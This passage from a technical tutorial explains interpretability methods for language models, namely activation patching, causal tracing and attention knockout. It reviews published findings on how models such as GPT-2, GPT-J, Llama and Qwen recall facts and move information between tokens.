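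The two prompts in the pair that changes only the place have the same answer, so the logit difference barely changes between them and normalising the score means dividing by roughly zero. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring something inside the model instead, such as how much a particular head attends to one of the names, or the output of a probe on a later vector. One can also look for an answer that neither prompt would give. If copying the vector at "was" from "Bob arrived after Ann" into the clean run makes the model answer "Bob", that vector probably referred to the second name rather than to Ann. The section on pointers uses this test again.

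Activation patching can find different parts of a model depending on which words the experimenter changes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified three main "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the final token. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching found at most one of the three. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, or added noise to them, almost every version of the method found all three. They suggest that changing the second "John" traces the answer's name or position, while the other changes trace only the names.

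Moving a filler word changes the token index of each name without changing the order of the names or the answer. "Yesterday Ann arrived before Bob" and "Ann arrived before Bob yesterday" have the same length, but each name is one token later in the first. Because the names are at different indices, the experimenter has to copy the vector at "Ann" in one sentence to "Ann" in the other, rather than to the token with the same index.

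Prompts about quantities also need to be chosen carefully. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) starts from "The number of a's in apple is" and changes the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. Either change alone raises the correct count from 1 to 2, while making both lowers it to 0. If a vector matters for both of the single changes, it is more likely to carry the count than the identity of the word or letter.

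### Noise or another word

An experimenter can add random noise to the input vectors of the important words instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that this disturbs more than the information it is meant to remove. On clean prompts, an average of 0.58 of the name movers' attention went to the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" preserved this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. Under noise, 0.26 of the heads' attention went to one name and 0.21 to the other.

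Noise also made the clean signal harder to restore. The name movers depend on earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads, to direct them away from the repeated name. Restoring the value vectors of the S-inhibition heads brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 with the swapped word, but only to 0.49 with noise. Noise probably sends other unusual signals through the model that the restored heads cannot correct.

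Noise is also less suited to tracing position because it can obscure the name "Ann" but still leaves her as the first person mentioned in the sentence. It is mainly useful when no replacement word has the same number of tokens.

If the noise is too weak, the model can still give the right answer, and there is nothing to restore.

### Restoring and disrupting

The procedure above restores clean vectors in a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. The opposite direction, noising, puts corrupted vectors into a clean run to see which of them damage the answer. The two can give very different results. Suppose that the answer depends on two components, A and B:

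| How the components work together | Restore A alone | Disrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both A and B | No effect | Damages the answer |
| Either A or B is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |

For this pair of prompts, restoring therefore tests whether a vector is sufficient, and disrupting tests whether it is necessary. If the information about who arrived first is present at both "Bob" and the full stop, disrupting only one of them may have no effect. An experimenter who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that neither token matters. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that factual recall involves this kind of redundancy.

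Some models also compensate when a component is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components made up for about 70 percent of the disrupted component's contribution, so a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3.

A successful restoration can also exaggerate the importance of a late component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the token "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back the answer because that output already includes the information the head copied. Restoring the head alone does not bring back the answer if "Peace" is still corrupted.

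### Probability or logit difference

A patch that adds 2 to a logit difference can have a small or large effect on the probability of the right word, depending on the logit difference the rest of the model has already produced. If the model is choosing between only two words, going from −6 to −4 raises that probability by about 1.6 percentage points, while going from −1 to 1 raises it by about 46.

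Using probability as the metric can also make it hard to detect heads that work against the correct answer. In an example from Zhang and Nanda, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompt. Patching a harmful head could lower this by at most 0.03, barely past their detection threshold. They missed a known harmful head, head 10 in layer 11, using probability but found it using the logit difference.

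The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise just from the wrong answer becoming less likely. In the worked example, a patch that only removed the model's preference between the names would move the difference from −1 to 0 and score 0.25. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, but they trust the logit difference most when the measures conflict.

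### Causal tracing on GPT-2 XL

Much of what researchers know about where models recall facts comes from an experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise, and applied it to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completed correctly.

A typical prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle". The clean run processes it normally. In the corrupted run, noise with three times the usual spread of the input vectors hides "The Space Needle". A third run starts with the same noisy input but restores one clean vector, at token $i$ after layer $\ell$. If $P$ is the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*$ is its probability in the corrupted run, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored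 vector are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ h_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that point. Dividing IE by TE gives a normalised score like the 0.75 above, with probability in place of the logit difference.

Meng and colleagues report that the noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, such as "Needle", recovered up to 8.7 points, almost half of the total effect, with the peak at layer 15. The vectors just before the prediction necessarily had strong effects too, but the researchers had not expected strong effects at such an early site in the middle of the prompt.

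They then tested the MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring the output of a single layer did very little, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention layers recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final token, where restoring the attention layers centred on layer 32 had the strongest effect, raising the probability from about 8.5 to 16.5 percent.

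Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the final token. Their average results fit this account, but individual facts vary. For "Windows Media Player", the important token is "Windows" rather than "Player", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it is "Mitsubishi". Patching only the last subject token would miss the important token in these cases.

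### Separating MLP layers from attention

Restoring the residual stream at "Needle" after layer 5 also gives all later layers at that token a cleaner input. The improvement might come from information already in the restored vector or from what later MLP layers computed from it.

Meng and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by cutting one of the paths. They saved the MLP outputs at the last subject token in the corrupted run, then restored a clean vector as before but kept the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while vectors from higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Evidently, the middle MLP layers turn the low-layer vectors into something useful, and the higher-layer vectors already contain the result. Freezing the attention outputs at that token made no comparable difference.

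*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from the same test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Across 501 facts, freezing the MLP layers greatly reduced the effect of early vectors, and this reduction shrank after layer 8. The researchers took layers 3 to 8 to be the important range. Freezing attention at the last subject token hardly changed the vectors' effect, although restoring the earliest attention layers there had a strong effect.

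The test freezes attention only at the subject, where it gathers information from earlier words. Attention at the final token still works normally and collects information from the subject, so attention may still be important for getting the fact to the prediction.

Later experiments have found that the pattern is common but not universal. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models and again found an early site with strong MLP effects at the last subject token and a late site with strong attention effects at the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models. The GPT and Llama models mostly fit the pattern, but in the models based on Qwen, restoring early attention layers at the subject had unusually large effects.

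But freezing those attention layers in the Qwen models had little effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, freezing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced recovery by 8 percent, while freezing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84 percent. Choe and colleagues conclude that freezing doesn't suppress attention enough. When they set the outputs to zero instead, the early attention layers again appeared important.

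The results may be compatible without that explanation. Early attention layers could assemble the name, for example by bringing "Space" to "Needle", and MLP layers could then recall where the building is. In that case, restoring the assembled name would help the model and deleting it would hurt. But freezing attention would do little after the experimenter had restored a clean vector containing the full name. The experiments show that Qwen needs early attention to recognise the subject, but not that its attention layers store the fact.

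### How much depends on the method

Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with swapped subjects. They matched prompts from the original dataset into 145 pairs with similar subjects, and restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The clear peak around layer 16 that appeared with noise was hardly visible with swapped subjects. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. But in some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, swapping words gave the sharper result.

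The choice of metric affected which part of the subject looked most important. With swapped words, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger effect in the last case.

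Restoring several layers together can also make a peak look sharper than it is. For groups of three, five and ten layers, Zhang and Nanda found peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Neighbouring layers may together have an effect that none has alone, or restoring them all may prevent corrupted information from entering between them. In either case, the result applies to the whole group and can't be attributed to its middle layer.

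These findings weaken the claim that a specific layer stores a fact. They do less to weaken the broader account of an early site at the subject and a later one at the final token. The freezing experiments separately support the role of MLP layers, although they also rely on adding noise and measuring probability.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account with ROME, a method that changes the weights of an MLP layer so that the model associates a subject with a new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME worked well. One might expect it to work best at the layer where tracing finds the original fact.

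Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found no such relationship. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at several layers. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, stronger tracing effects were weakly correlated with worse editing (−0.13). Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

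Part of the explanation may be that there was little variation to predict, since ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and another dataset. Tracing predicted success somewhat better when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely resembles tracing itself. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

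Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing identifies where information is present when the model processes a prompt, while editing requires finding a place where a change can override that information. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit may succeed at a layer that normally contributes little to the fact.

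The averages can still help somewhat in choosing which layers to edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports much worse results from editing late MLP layers or attention layers than from editing the MLP layers that tracing had identified. So tracing can identify a good general range of layers without showing which one to edit for a particular fact. Similarly, if changing a layer's weights alters how a model orders names, that layer may not be where the model normally computes their order.

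### Correct answers with different causes

A model can give a correct answer without recalling the relevant fact. It might say that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden only because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts from the dataset used in the original tracing experiment, all of which GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on such a shortcut, and that 365 of the facts had subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

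They built new sets of prompts to separate four cases. For exact recall, they used well-known facts that the model completed correctly and consistently across paraphrases. For shortcuts, they used invented people whose birthplaces the model could not have memorised, and kept the examples it answered confidently. They counted inconsistent answers as guesses and used ordinary Wikipedia sentences as a comparison. They then traced 1,000 examples of each case in GPT-2 XL.

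Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Guesses and ordinary sentences depended more on late layers at the final token, and shortcuts had no single decisive location. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, shortcuts and guesses in nearly equal numbers, the average still showed the peak at the subject, although about two thirds of the individual examples did not.

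The result supports the account by Meng and colleagues for facts that the model has memorised, but it makes averages over all correct answers hard to interpret. The same problem could easily arise with names in a list. A model that always chooses the first name would answer "Ann arrived before Bob. The first to arrive was" correctly without using the word "before", but it would fail if "before" were changed to "after". Testing both prompts, as step 1 above requires, rules out this shortcut before any patching.

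### Where a vector matters, what it contains and how it travels

Suppose the vector at "Bob" after layer 8 has a score of 0.75. The vector then affects the answer for these prompts, but a single score can't show what it encodes. It might encode that Bob arrived second, that the earlier name is the answer, or simply "Ann". Any of these would help turn "Bob" into "Ann" at the final token. Patching with other pairs from the table of names can rule some of them out.

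An effect measured in one run may also change when another part of the model changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) study this problem in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* for two components, one of which feeds into the other. Patching them one at a time can miss an interaction between them. In 171 of 185 experiments on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both together.

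They propose a direct test with four measurements. Let $A'$ and $B'$ be the replaced outputs. The test compares the effect of replacing B before and after changing A:

$$\big(m_{A',B'} - m_{A',B}\big) - \big(m_{A,B'} - m_{A,B}\big)$$

In the term $m_{A',B}$, the experimenter has to hold B at its clean output, because B would otherwise react to the change in A. If replacing B adds 0.5 with A unchanged but only 0.1 after A has changed, the difference is −0.4, and the 0.5 is a poor guide to how A and B work together. For the S-inhibition and name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by only 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run. A planned repetition on 24 new prompts also found small changes. Kadu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests that in at least one well-studied case, effects measured one head at a time can still hold when heads are changed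 together.

Patching also doesn't show which route the information took. In the invented grid, information is at "Bob" after layer 8 and at "was" after layer 12. A head at "was" may have read it directly from "Bob", or another head may first have copied it to the full stop or to "first", and "was" received it from there in a later layer. Both routes could give the same scores at "Bob" and "was". Telling them apart requires attention knockout, which stops "was" from attending to "Bob" in layers 9 to 12.

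## Blocking attention to see when information arrives: factual recall

Attention knockout can show whether information moves directly from "Bob" to "was". The experimenter blocks attention from "was" to "Bob", leaves everything else in place, and checks whether the model still answers "Ann".

Geva and colleagues introduced the method to study how GPT models complete facts such as "Beats Music is owned by", and other researchers have since applied it to Llama and Mistral models.

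### How attention knockout works

Knockout extends the causal mask to chosen earlier positions. Let $N$ be the final token and $B$ the set of positions to block. In every head of every layer in a chosen window, the experimenter sets

$$s_{Nj} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } j \in B$$

The final token then can't read from $B$ in those layers. If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer in a normal run and $p_B$ its probability in the blocked run, the effect is

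$$\text{relative change} = \frac{p_B - p}{p}$$

A fall from 0.50 to 0.20 is a change of −60 percent. Moving the window up one layer at a time gives a curve showing which layers matter.

Causal tracing can show that the vector at "Needle" matters for completing "The Space Needle is in downtown". Attention knockout can then show in which layers information moves from "Needle" to the final token.

Masking a token also increases attention to the remaining tokens, because the softmax redistributes the blocked token's weight among them. In the earlier example, the head gave "Ann" a weight of 0.95 and "Bob" 0.05. With "Ann" masked, "Bob" gets the full weight of 1, and a head that copies names now writes "Bob" about as strongly as it used to write "Ann". Masking therefore adds support for the wrong answer as well as removing support for the right one. An experimenter can avoid this by setting the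 weight to zero after the softmax, as Yan and Jia do in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025). The head then writes 0.05 times "Bob" and nothing else, although its weights no longer sum to one. If the two methods give clearly different results, part of masking's effect comes from the redistributed attention.

Blocking attention in a single layer often changes little, because heads in the next layer can read the same token. Geva and colleagues blocked windows of 9 of GPT-2's 48 layers and 5 of GPT-J's 28. When they varied the width from 1 to 21 layers, wider windows gave larger drops, but the overall pattern stayed the same, except that blocking the relation in just one layer of GPT-2 had no noticeable effect. This suggests that the model reads the relation over several layers.

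### The relation arrives before the subject

In their main experiment, Geva and colleagues used 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J did. They divided each prompt into its subject, such as "Beats Music" in "Beats Music is owned by", and all the other words, which they treated as expressing the relation. They then blocked the final token from attending to one group or the other.

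Blocking attention to the relation words reduced the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers, while blocking attention to the subject reduced it by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. In prompts such as "The headquarter of WWE is in", where part of the relation comes before the subject, information about the subject still reached the final token in the same range of layers, so the order of arrival doesn't simply follow the order of the words.

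These drops depend partly on whether the first token of the prompt is also blocked. Blocking it usually damaged the prediction a lot, whatever the token was. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation fell from about 20 percent to less than 5. The first token is often an attention sink, so blocking it probably forces many heads to move their unused attention to other tokens. The 40 percent figure is therefore a better estimate of how much the model relies on the subject, though it may be slightly low because some subjects begin with the first token.

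The timing makes sense if the relation words need less processing than the subject. Geva and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the attention layers' input vectors with versions from lower layers. When they used the raw embeddings of the relation words, attention produced the answer for only 5 percent of the prompts. With the vectors from after the first layer, this rose to 59 percent. Replacing the subject vectors reduced the rate by up to half, and continued to reduce it until the replacements came from much later layers.

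### Why the final token reads the last subject token

In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the causal mask prevents "Space" from attending to "Needle", so at "Space" the model can't yet distinguish the tower from the Space Shuttle. "Needle" can attend to both words, so it is the only subject token whose vector can represent the whole name.

Geva and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 by blocking attention to all but one of the subject tokens. The prediction usually stayed the same when the last subject token was left unblocked, but its probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent when only an earlier subject token was.

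The tokens after the subject can also attend to the whole name, so they could pass it on to the final token.

### What attention takes from the subject

Knockout shows that the final token depends on information from the subject, but not what that information is. To find out, Geva and colleagues applied the model's unembedding matrix to the vector at the last subject token, as if the model were about to predict a word there. For "Iron Man", the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, compared with 4 percent for the average of the subject's raw embeddings.

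Most of this process, called enrichment, happens in early MLP layers. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced the share of related words by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

The enriched vector contains many facts, and the prompt asks for only one. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words at the subject, in the cases where an attention layer then made it the top word in its own output at the final token. Geva and colleagues call this an extraction event. Attention extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68 percent of the prompts in GPT-2, while MLP layers did so for 31 percent. Blocking different tokens changed how often attention extracted the answer:

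| What the final token cannot read | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything except the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Everything except the first token | 0% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that factual recall takes three steps. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to its representation, information about the relation reaches the final token, and attention then uses the relation to extract the right fact from the subject's representation.

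Some attention heads seem to store facts themselves. In 30 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose value and output matrices link a subject token directly to the answer. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple". These figures are approximate because the researchers applied the matrices to raw embeddings, while the heads receive enriched vectors.

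The three steps don't fully explain some of the results in the table. Attention still extracted the answer for about 30 percent of the prompts when the final token couldn't read the subject. In GPT-2, it did so for 44 percent when the final token could read only itself and the last subject token. If the subject comes first, these two tokens have no information about the relation beyond a final word such as "by". In some cases the answer may be the subject's best-known attribute, or the usual answer for that kind of question.

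### The additive account

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that the model may not need to use the relation to choose among the subject's facts. Take "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others raise the scores of countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" wins because it gets support from both. With invented numbers, and only three words in the vocabulary:

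| Source of the scores | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject alone | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Relation alone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.49 |
| Both | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.95 |

To look for this pattern, Chughtai and colleagues calculated how much each head adds to the score of a word, and which tokens that contribution comes from. If $u_a$ is the unembedding vector for the answer, and we ignore normalisation, a head's contribution is

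$$u_a \cdot h_N = \sum_{j \le N} A_{Nj}\; u_a \cdot (W_O v_j)$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one source token. A head counts as a subject head if the subject tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation tokens, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise.

They tested 106 prompts covering ten relations, mostly on Pythia-2.8B. All three kinds of head helped to produce the answer, as did the MLP layers at the final token:

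| Part of the model | What it raises | Share of the answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the right kind | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% |
| MLP layers | Many answers of the right kind | 30% |

These shares leave out several parts that worked against the answer. The balance also varies between relations. For "plays the sport of", removing the subject heads' direct contribution increased the loss by 17 percent, while removing the relation heads' direct contribution increased it by 254 percent. For questions about the main nutrient in a food, the increases were 191 percent for the subject heads and 11 percent for the relation heads.

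Mixed heads can raise the answer's score using both the subject and the relation words. For a prompt about which sport the baseball player Mike Trout plays, one head added 0.52 to the score of "baseball" from his name and 0.60 from the relation words.

Measuring only the score of "Italy" minus the score of "Spain" would miss most of what the relation heads do, because they raise both scores by similar amounts. It is better here to measure the probability of the answer, or to compare the answer's score with that of a word that isn't a country.

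### Telling the two accounts apart

The drops in the knockout experiments fit both accounts. In the invented example, the model only adds the two contributions, yet removing the subject's contribution lowers the probability of "Italy" by 48 percent, and removing the relation's lowers it by 47 percent. The order of the two stages also fits both accounts. In Pythia-2.8B, an important relation head is in layer 13 and the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues list are in layers 16 to 22, so relation information can also arrive first in an additive model.

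The accounts differ in what should happen to the subject's contribution when the relation changes. If the model simply adds, the Colosseum should raise "Italy" just as much when the prompt asks about something other than a country. If it uses the relation to extract one fact, the increase should mostly disappear. Let $z_{s,r}$ be the score of "Italy" for subject $s$ and relation $r$, with $s'$ and $r'$ as replacements that have nothing to do with Italy. The experimenter can calculate

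$$\big(z_{s,r} - z_{s',r}\big) - \big(z_{s,r'} - z_{s',r'}\big)$$

With the numbers above, an additive model gives $(8-3)-(5-0)=0$. A model in which the Colosseum raises the score for "Italy" only when the prompt asks for a country gives $(8-3)-(0-0)=5$. The test must use scores rather than probabilities, because the softmax would make even additive contributions appear to interact. Measuring the attention heads separately also helps, because an MLP layer could combine the subject and relation later.

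A head's query affects only how much the head reads from the subject, so a model can select a fact through attention only by changing which heads read the subject. Chughtai and colleagues looked for this by keeping Michael Jordan as the subject and changing the relation. A subject head that promoted "basketball" did so even when the prompt asked for his country. They found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an understandable way, and all dealt with countries.

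This favours the additive account for the facts they tested, but the evidence is limited. They chose simple categories such as sports, countries and cities, for which a relation head can easily raise the scores of all the likely answers. This would be harder for "The mother of Ada Lovelace was", where the relation allows almost any woman's name. They also found all three kinds of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the models in the knockout experiment, so the disagreement doesn't come only from using different models. A stronger test would run the Colosseum prompt but replace the heads' attention weights on the subject with those from a prompt with a different relation. If the score of "Italy" hardly changed, those heads would not be using the relation to select it.

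### Llama and Mistral models

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) also found the late transfer from the subject to the final token in newer models, including three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. Blocking attention to the subject did the most damage in layers somewhat above the middle of the network. In nearly all of these models, blocking attention to the first token also had a strong effect.

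Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured the transfer in Llama-3-8B for both right and wrong answers. They blocked attention to the subject in windows of five layers and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For correct answers, the effect was strongest in the middle layers.

The researchers divided 8,787 wrong answers into two groups by how much blocking the subject affected them. The first group contains the 1,406 answers that were affected at least as much as correct answers were. In these, the model strongly associates the wrong answer with the subject, as in "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". The answers in the second group have little to do with the subject.

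Other measurements support the comparison. Disturbing the vectors at the subject or at the final token had similar effects on correct answers and on wrong answers tied to the subject. A classifier using the final token's vector scored 0.93 at separating correct answers from wrong answers unrelated to the subject, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.69 when the wrong answers were tied to the subject. Strong transfer of information from the subject therefore shows that the model relies on an association with the subject, but not that the association gives the right answer.

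Yan and Jia found that attention and MLP layers divided the task differently when Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct listed three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, the attention output at the final token raised the score of the subject's own name, while the scores of the answers stayed near zero. MLP layers at the final token then raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention and MLP layers lowered the scores of the earlier answers, so the model didn't repeat itself.

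This evidence suggests that attention brings the subject to the final token and MLP layers there recall the answers, whereas in the three-step account attention brings the answer itself. The type of question could explain the difference, because one subject has to lead to several answers in this study. Even within the study, attention raised the answers more clearly for cities than for songs or films. Another possibility is that attention carries information about the answers in a form that an MLP layer can use but the unembedding matrix doesn't reveal.

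A knockout curve would look similar in both cases. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) make this point about methods that trace information flow in general. They give the example of a small model that counts letters, where the path from the letters to the answer could carry which letter it is, where it occurs or how often it occurs. To find out which, they trained a second model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same internal vector. The vector encodes whatever those inputs have in common.

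### Relations and early attention in Qwen models

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, studied what individual attention heads carry about the relation between two people or things. They used three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They recorded each head's output just before the model named the second person or thing, then trained a linear probe to identify the relation. The probe saw five examples of each relation and had to choose among five relations, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

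The probe was 90 to 91 percent accurate when given the full output of each head. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent when it was given only what the heads had read from the last subject token. Most of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from other tokens, as both accounts of factual recall would predict. The subject still carries some information about the relation, perhaps because certain kinds of subject tend to appear with certain relations. In Qwen3, accuracy was only 75 percent when the probe was given the combined state of the attention layer instead of the separate head outputs. These results don't establish that the model uses the information to choose its answer.

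The main evidence that Qwen models recall facts differently comes from Choe and colleagues, who found that early attention layers play a larger role in enriching the subject in these models. They set layer outputs at the last subject token to zero and measured how many related words the model could still produce. This test doesn't show when the final token reads the subject, so Qwen could still use the same later steps as other models.

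Choe and colleagues also traced 100 facts whose subjects are a single token, and the Qwen models still depended more on early attention than the GPT models did. Joining the parts of a name, the explanation suggested earlier, therefore can't be the whole reason for the difference. Even with a single-token subject, attention can bring in information from earlier words, or a head can attend to the subject itself and transform its vector through the value and output matrices.

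The difference doesn't follow model families exactly. Setting early attention to zero also had a large effect in Llama-3.2-3B, and results were inconsistent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained. Choe and colleagues compared MLP layer width, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none consistently predicted which models relied on early attention.

### Information that takes another route

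If blocking the final token from attending to the subject has little effect, information about the subject may have reached it through another token. Chughtai and colleagues found this in Pythia-6.9B. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 6 in layer 26 raised the logit for "basketball" while attending only to the relation words, and for David Beckham it raised the logit for "soccer". When the researchers blocked the relation words from attending to the subject, the head raised the logits for the same sports for every player. The relation words had evidently picked up information about the player, which the head then used.

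In the smaller Pythia-2.8B, relation heads mostly raised the scores of the same words regardless of the subject. Indirect routes may therefore be more common in larger models, although this comparison involves only two models.

To test for an indirect route, the experimenter can block each route separately and then both together. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Blocked connection | Probability of "basketball" |
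|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Final token cannot read the subject | 0.65 |
| Relation words cannot read the subject | 0.75 |
| Neither can read the subject | 0.05 |

Either route alone is usually enough to produce the answer, so blocking only the direct one understates how much the model relies on the subject.

In "Ann arrived before Bob. The first to arrive was", five tokens lie between "Bob" and "was", and any of them could pass on information about "Bob". Blocking "was" and all five of these tokens from attending to "Bob" in every layer prevents attention from carrying information from "Bob" to "was". If the block starts at layer 9, one of the five tokens may already have attended to "Bob" in layer 7. In a hybrid model, the experimenter also has to block the non-attention layers that move information between tokens.

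### Windows that hide the order

A wide window makes it hard to tell which of two transfers happens first. If relation information reaches the final token in layer 20 and subject information reaches it in layer 24, many nine-layer windows include both layers, so the two curves overlap. This is especially a problem in small models. Endy and colleagues point out that nine layers can make up 37.5 percent of such a network and recommend narrower windows.

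The layer at which a transfer appears also depends on how researchers label the windows. Geva and colleagues plot each result at the middle of the window, while Endy and colleagues plot it at the first layer. With nine-layer windows, the same transfer appears four layers earlier when plotted at the first layer.

To find the order more precisely, an experimenter can block the final token's attention to an earlier token from a given layer to the top. Suppose that blocking the subject from layer 30 upwards halves the probability of the answer, but blocking it from layer 36 upwards has no effect. The final token has then received the subject information it uses by layer 35. Repeating the test for the relation shows whether that information arrives earlier. It also helps to test individual prompts, because an average over 1,200 facts can show two clear stages even if some prompts follow a different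 order.

### Blocking creates conditions the model has never seen

During training, the model can attend to every earlier token that its usual mask allows. Blocking attention therefore creates a condition the model was not trained on, and a drop in probability may partly reflect this disruption rather than missing information. Endy and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that effects concentrated in particular layers suggest that specific information is missing.

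Their own results show how unpredictable the effects of knockout can be. They adapted it to Mamba-1, which uses a mechanism other than attention to pass information between tokens. When they stopped the final token from using its own input through this mechanism in the last nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They could not explain why. It seems unlikely that the final token normally carries information against the correct answer for almost every fact.

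A few controls make a drop easier to interpret. The experimenter can leave the first token readable, compare masking with setting the weights to zero, and block other tokens that receive about as much attention. The experimenter can also replace information instead of removing it. For example, when "was" reads from "Bob", the experimenter can supply the key and value that "Bob" has in "Ann arrived after Bob", while the other tokens keep theirs. The head still has a normal set of tokens to attend to, so a change in the answer is more likely to come from the difference between "before" and "after".

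## Identifying the heads that carry position

Suppose knockout has shown that information moves from "Bob" to "was" somewhere in four layers of GPT-2 small. Each layer has 12 heads, so there are 48 candidates, most of which probably carry no information about who arrived first. Researchers can narrow these down with several methods, but the methods measure different things, so a head can look important in one and irrelevant in another.

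### Patching one head's output

The procedure is the same as for the residual stream, except that the experimenter copies only what one head writes at one token.

This gives the head's total effect, including everything that later layers do with its output, so a large effect doesn't show that the head itself writes the answer. If one head writes "first name" at "was", and a later head uses this to find and copy "Ann", they will both have large effects.

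### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures only what a head itself adds to the answer's score, as Chughtai and colleagues did for factual recall. Before unembedding the final vector, the model divides it by a measure of its size, $\sigma$. If we keep $\sigma$ at its value from the normal run, everything else is linear, and a head's contribution to the logit difference is

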